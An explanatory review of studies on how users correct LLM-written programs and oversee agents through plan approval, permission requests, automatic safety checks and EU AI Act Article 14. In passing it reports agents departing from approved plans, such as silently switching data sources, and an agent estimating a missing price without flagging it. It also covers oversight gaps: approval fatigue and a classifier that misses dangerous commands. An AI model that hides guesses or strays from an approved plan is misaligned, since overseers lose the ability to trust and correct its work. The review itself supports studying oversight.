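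In the ordinary chat, only 43% of instructions were accurate. Students also made requests that gave the model little information. About a quarter of the time, they pasted the code back and asked the model to debug it, which succeeded in 11% of database cases and 30% of Python cases. When students supplied an example of the expected output in Python cases, the repair succeeded 12.5% of the time. Examples can work very well when software uses them to choose between candidate programs, as TiCoder does, but in the chat GPT-3.5 had to infer the repair from the example.

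When a program had several faults, an accurate instruction could still miss some of them. The published percentages imply that IntelliExplain's users gave 47 accurate instructions that covered every fault, and GPT-3.5 repaired the program in 43 of those cases. It also succeeded in 13 of 18 cases where the instruction was accurate but incomplete. Yan and colleagues noticed that incomplete instructions sometimes worked when the code needed a complete rewrite, because the model corrected other faults while rewriting it. A local repair would probably have left those faults in place.

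### Why so few programs end up right

For a program that starts out wrong, a rough estimate of the chance of a repair is:

```text
chance that the user objects
  × chance that the objection is right
  × chance that the model applies it
```

With IntelliExplain, users gave feedback in 56.7% of the database conversations, and 52.8% of that feedback was accurate. When the feedback was accurate, GPT-3.5 repaired the query about 74% of the time, averaged across the different kinds of feedback. Together, these rates suggest that accurate feedback led to a repaired query in about 22% of the conversations. Using the 60% repair rate for accurate instructions in the ordinary chat instead lowers the estimate to 18%.

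| | User objects | Objection is right | Model applies it | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, ordinary chat | 52% | 38% | 60% | 12% | 10% |
| SQL, IntelliExplain | 57% | 53% | 74% | 22% | 22% |
| Python, ordinary chat | 66% | 42% | 95% | 26% | 26% |
| Python, IntelliExplain | 97% | 64% | 83% | 51% | 52% |

The estimates are close to the actual results partly because all the figures in a row come from the same conversations. They divide up the failures but don't test the formula independently.

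Using the formula to predict the effect of an improvement also requires assuming that the three chances are independent, which they probably aren't. An error that is easy to notice is likely to be easy to describe and repair as well. If a better summary led more people to object, the additional objections would tend to concern harder errors, and a smaller share of them might be right.

Even so, the table shows that success on the database questions would have risen only from 22% to 30% if GPT-3.5 had applied every accurate objection perfectly. The other 70% would have stayed wrong because the user didn't object or gave the wrong correction.

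Newer models are better at applying corrections. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in answers to difficult questions, many of them about software, and asked models to improve the answers. One planted error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive users, so that it would delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash corrected the planted errors 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, corrected them 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without it.

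Putting 95.6% into the SQL estimate gives about 29%. This is only an illustration, since the feedback in that experiment came from a model that knew exactly what the error was. A newer model would also write better queries and probably better summaries. Yan and colleagues tried IntelliExplain with GPT-4 and one student, after replacing the questions that GPT-4 could answer unaided. The student solved 30% of the database questions and 50% of the Python exercises, but one person's results can't show how much a stronger model helps.

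### Corrections that go wrong

#### The model ignores a right correction

In four IntelliExplain cases, GPT-3.5 failed to apply an instruction that was accurate and complete. In another conversation, the model did not apply a student's accurate correction until the student reworded it. A user who can't read code may well conclude from such a failure that the correction was wrong.

Stronger models also fail to apply some of the feedback they receive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, a second model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly, and levelled off below what the models could have reached by applying all the feedback. On a set of competition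 mathematics problems, the gap was 15% to 25% even for the best models. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options.

None of these were programming tasks, and the strongest model was Claude 3.7, which is now old. An office worker also has an advantage over the second model because they can state the right value.

#### The model obeys a wrong one

Nearly half the feedback on IntelliExplain's database queries was inaccurate, and none of the inaccurate feedback led to a successful repair. Some students using the ordinary chat asked for changes based on their own arithmetic mistakes. When feedback was ambiguous, GPT-3.5 often acted on an assumption instead of requesting clarification.

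Every program in these studies was wrong to begin with, so a bad correction could do little harm. SPLASH gives some idea of the risk to correct programs, since its annotators wrongly rejected 3.6% of the 427 correct queries they saw. Breaking correct programs at a similar rate would have cancelled FlowMind's gain from feedback. A wrong objection does damage only if the model acts on it, but a model that is better at following instructions will also act on more wrong objections.

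#### The repair breaks something else

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well working code survives repeated changes. Six models each wrote 542 short Python programs and then carried out seven requests, such as checking for invalid input or accepting new types of input. Every request included an instruction to preserve what already worked. The researchers reran the original tests after each request.

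Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct. This usually happened because new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, and less often because the model dropped an earlier requirement. Current models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The requests also added features, whereas a reviewer's corrections would mostly remove faults, and a reviewer is unlikely to make seven changes to a short program. But a correction can still break something without the user noticing, because the user checks the change they asked for and has no reason to recheck the rest.

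More recent agents have similar trouble when they build on their own work. *MT-Web2Code* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on successive changes to web pages. The agents did about equally well at every stage if each change began from a correct page, but much worse at later stages if it began from the agent's own previous version. A mistake that the model has already corrected can also return, as in a chessboard program described in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026), though this was much rarer in the study than damage to working features.

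Sending several corrections together may be less likely to break a program than sending them one at a time. *SWE-IF* (2025) measured how often models broke working code while following instructions that shouldn't have changed the code's behavior. On average, models broke the code in 5.76% of cases when they received five instructions at once, compared with 9.31% when they received them one after another. But the models followed more of the instructions when they came separately, so a user who sends several corrections together has to check that the model made all of them.

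The most effective protection in the study by Ma and colleagues was to run the earlier tests after each change. If the new code failed, the system returned to the last version that had passed and let the model try once more. This raised the share of DeepSeek-V3's final programs that were correct from 75.8% to 87.9%, and it was the only strategy that helped all six models. A non-programmer has no test suite, but a system could build a small one from the examples they have accepted. If the office worker has confirmed the right answer for a table of three funds, the system can check for that answer after every correction without asking the worker again.

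### When to stop

The loop should end when the user has read the latest summary and approves the program, but it may also end because they run out of time or patience. IntelliExplain had one button to mark a program as complete and another to skip a question that the model seemed unable to solve. If a tool offers only "approve" and "correct", a tired user may approve a program just to get rid of it. A workflow that sends payments or emails should not run if the user gives up.

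Limiting the number of rounds also helps. The slowdown that Jiang and colleagues found suggests a limit of about three or four attempts at the same fault. After that, a fresh program, a direct edit to the summary, or a colleague who can read the code is more likely to help than another explanation from the user. More rounds can still improve accuracy, but they require a very patient reviewer. *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4o with a simulated expert who had the correct query and gave feedback for up to 25 steps. Accuracy rose from about 35% to 92%, so roughly one query in twelve was still wrong when the process stopped.

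Another model may fail to recognize that a fault has been fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had corrected a planted error with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The remaining choices weren't all for the wrong answer, because it could also declare a tie, but a judge that misses so many corrections can't replace the user's approval.

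### Reusing a correction

Cook and colleagues, a JPMorganChase team that includes two of FlowMind's authors, built a system that saves experts' explanations, so someone who has explained that "February" is part of a fund's name should not have to explain it again. After each successful repair, the model lists its mistakes, identifies what the expert told it, and rewrites this as a general lesson. It stores the lesson with the question and the approved query.

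The researchers later repeated the questions without feedback. The most elaborate version of the system answered 81.7% correctly, up from 32.9% before it had any memories. This was still about ten percentage points below its accuracy with the expert's help, even though the approved queries were in its memory. For a simpler version, adding the written lessons to the stored queries lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 64.5%.

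A system can easily derive too broad a rule from a correction. After the February correction, it might ignore months in questions about funds, and then mishandle a request for the funds that filed their reports in February. The user approved a change to one program and may never see the rule. *MIRA* (2026) addresses part of this problem for database queries by requiring evidence that the same error has recurred before a stored correction can influence a new query.

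## Approving the plans of agents and office automations

Many current tools require the user's approval before there is any code to summarise. An agent, an LLM system that chooses its own actions as it works, often starts by showing the user a plan in ordinary language. The plan can have the same short numbered steps as a summary, but it describes intended actions rather than an existing program.

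### One task, before and after

Suppose the office worker asks an assistant to email every client who holds a fund that spends more than 1% of its net assets on commission. The two texts below are hand-written illustrations.

**Plan, before any code exists**

1. Find the funds with high commission costs.
2. Find the clients who hold them.
3. Write a short notice.
4. Email the notice to those clients.

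**Summary of a finished program**

1. For each fund, divide gross commission by net assets.
2. Keep the funds where the result is at least 0.01.
3. For each of those funds, go through the clients in `clients_2025` who hold it and email each one the notice.

The summary gives the worker at least two reasons to object. The program uses last year's client list, and a client who holds two of the funds will get two emails. Neither problem appears in the plan because the model hasn't made those choices yet. An agent with this plan might open the current client list, find no email addresses in it, and switch to the old one without contradicting any line of the approved plan.

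Software or a programmer can check a summary against the code, but neither can check a plan against the agent's actions until the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level argument error, meaning a wrong value passed to a function.

### What approval permits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it studies the code and presents a written plan. According to an unofficial copy of the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and start in auto mode, approve it and accept the file edits, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. This choice matters as much as the plan because it affects who reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's official version of the page, the agent in manual mode stops before most actions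 that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in the user's place.

xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent explores the code and opens a preview of its plan before it edits anything. xAI recommends this for unclear requirements and changes with a large impact, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that saved plans for developers most often covered the steps, the files involved and how to test the result. An office worker would probably get more from a plan that named the records the agent will use, the people it will contact and any irreversible actions it will take.

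Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is closer to office work because it browses websites, writes code and handles files. Each step of its plan has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat or press "Accept". The agents work from the same text the user reads. The designers note that a plan written as a Python program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

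| Tool | What the user sees | What approval permits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A written plan | Work begins, with as much further review as the user chose |
| xAI's agent | A preview of the plan | The agent can start editing |
| Magentic-UI | Steps that the user can edit | The run begins, but irreversible actions need separate approval |

Magentic-UI can also turn a completed task, such as booking an employee's daily shuttle to work, into a reusable office automation. An LLM reads the record of the run, including the user's messages, and summarizes it as a plan that the user can inspect, edit and run again. But the agents reinterpret the plan on every run, so if the booking site changes, they may do something the employee has never seen. A saved program would be more likely to repeat its old steps or fail.

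### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plan by editing it. The 248 participants were given six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, with an agent based on GPT-3.5 that acted only in a simulation. About half the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split the steps of the plan. Independently of this, about half supervised the agent's actions and could correct each one, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

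| What participants could do | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Supervise actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

Editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans. The differences in correct results were not significant.

Editing did the most harm to plans that were already good. Three tasks began with a perfect plan, and editing lowered the average plan quality in all three. In one, the agent had to set a weekday alarm and change it for Thursday. It succeeded for 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, and for 75% and 82% in the two groups that could.

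Editing helped only a little with a faulty plan for two currency transactions. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one unless somebody split the step. In the two groups that could edit the plan, only 10% and 13% of people got the right result. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the fault is easy to miss because a sentence that mentions both transactions reads naturally. The plan was certain to fail for the two groups that couldn't edit it, yet only 11% and 20% of people in them said they didn't trust it.

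Across all six tasks, participants' trust in the plan matched its quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. That figure slightly understates how well participants judged the plans, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. Their credit card plan was imperfect, but it led to the right result 78% of the time with no human involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is better evidence that people trust plans too easily.

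The study also shows that the agent often failed after a good plan was approved, producing a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it received a perfect plan. Nearly half of these failures involved a wrong value, such as a date or an amount, and almost as many happened because the agent couldn't produce a valid action. Results for individual tasks suggest that most of the failures came from one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without human involvement, it got the trip right 6% of the time. Supervising its actions raised this to 23%, but editing the plan alone didn't help.

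A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes. The study also can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because all three high-risk tasks had imperfect plans and all three low-risk tasks had perfect ones. As in Virk and Liu's survey, the researchers chose the requests, so participants weren't checking a plan against their own purpose.

### Planning while the work goes on

Participants in the study by He and colleagues couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. One of them suggested a cycle of planning, testing and planning again. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists that works this way. The researcher and an agent share a plan, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They run the steps one at a time, correct the results and use them to revise the later steps.

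Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat for questions from their own projects. With Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 plan steps, added 12 and deleted 4. They found it easier to steer than the chat (median rating 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about as easy to use. They spent 34% of the session just reading output, compared with 54% with the chat. But they didn't rate the results as more useful, and since the questions had no known answers, the study can't show whether the results were more accurate. The participants were also experts working on their own subject, so they were unusually well placed to judge a plan.

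Mozannar and colleagues measured Magentic-UI's accuracy with a simulated user, an LLM that had human-written instructions for each question. On 162 test questions, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user's help. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when Magentic-UI had none, so better plans may explain only part of the gain.

Twelve people then tried the system. Many edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences, and several said the agents followed it faithfully. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), apparently drawing on the same sessions, reports that people and agents together got one task wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't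 find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. A plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would not have warned them, because the agent guessed only after its search had failed.

The researchers next tested three ways of presenting a finished run, again with 12 people. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between the designs. When people accepted wrong answers, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. This is worrying for plan approval, because the user can see only the process at that stage.

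Their final design built on the list of requirements and assumptions. In another study with 12 people, this design helped participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who had used the old display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

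### The hundredth request

An agent can ask for permission before each action, with or without also showing a plan. This gives the user more to check, but it can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when so many requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Approval requests are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports examined in that paper. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved a request that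 didn't show what the command would do to the files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. The company was arguing for a feature that replaces most requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. On its own, the 97% is also weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with them more, but a user may reject a good plan because they want more detail or have changed their mind.

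Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

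The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same test, and a check that blocks too many would create a different burden. But the testers were professionals, and most approved a command that was meant to look dangerous, so a layperson would have even less chance of recognising one.

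People also seem to become more lenient over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 developers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As the developers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The researchers interpret this as habit, but some reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that certain agents were reliable. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

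Many people turn off approval requests. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and three said they read them carefully.

### Asking less often

Approving a plan once instead of approving every action can reduce the user's burden, but the user then never sees the details where the agent can go wrong. Most other remedies are meant to reserve the user's attention for the actions that matter.

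#### Review by consequence

Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user can reverse them. Its developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and clicking a button might. An LLM therefore judges each click in context. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, although two others preferred too many approval requests to too few.

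This kind of sorting is only as reliable as the labels and the model that applies them. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many people who don't write code will soon be dividing review with a model in this way.

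Users who judge each action separately can also miss a harmful combination. An agent might be allowed to read client records and to send email, but not to email those records to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. A plain log could contain the same facts, but the user would have to connect them.

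The approval request should also describe the command's effect, not just the command, and a trial run can often supply that information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the user is notified but has no control.

#### Standing limits

A system can restrict what an agent can access, regardless of what the user approves. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in isolated containers, and users can give it a list of permitted websites. It must ask before visiting any other site. These limits don't depend on anyone paying attention, but someone has to set them up. Anthropic calls this kind of isolation safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

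Users under pressure also tend to set limits that are too wide. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had written a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, which is almost the same as permitting everything. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, offers a version of "Always Allow" that applies only within a specific boundary. But an agent can still make mistakes within a narrow limit, such as emailing the wrong clients when it has permission to email clients.

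#### Approval of changes

If an agent has to depart from its plan, it can pause for the user's approval again. When Magentic-UI needs a new plan, it returns to the planning stage and waits for the user to accept one. Three participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves, and three wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Highlighting the differences, as with a revised summary, would help with both complaints.

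Recognising a departure from the plan is harder. In Magentic-UI, an LLM decides whether the current plan still works, so a switch to last year's client list might count as ordinary progress on step 2. A stricter system could require the user's approval whenever the agent uses a new source of data or contacts someone new. That would catch the old client list, but the user would have to answer more requests.

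#### Referral to an expert

Some decisions need a person who can read the code or who knows the systems involved. Consulting such a person is rarely worth the cost and delay for a single question, but it can be for an automation that will run every week.

An expert's review of a finished program remains useful until someone changes the program or the systems it depends on. A review of a saved plan is less useful, because an agent may carry out the same plan differently next time. An office that wants an expert to check its automations only once would therefore do better to have the agent write a program than to save a plan that the agent must reinterpret on each run.

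### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which the article mentions by name.

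Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every plan or action. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works. But an approval button that people press by habit would be weak evidence of effective oversight. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the person who typed the request may not be a suitable reviewer.

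Most office automations fall outside these rules. A question about fund commissions is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a workflow that ranks job applicants or assesses whether a person can repay a loan could well count, because Annex III of the Act lists uses in recruitment and credit.

The rules for those uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the affected requirements. The final amendments took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date as August 2028.
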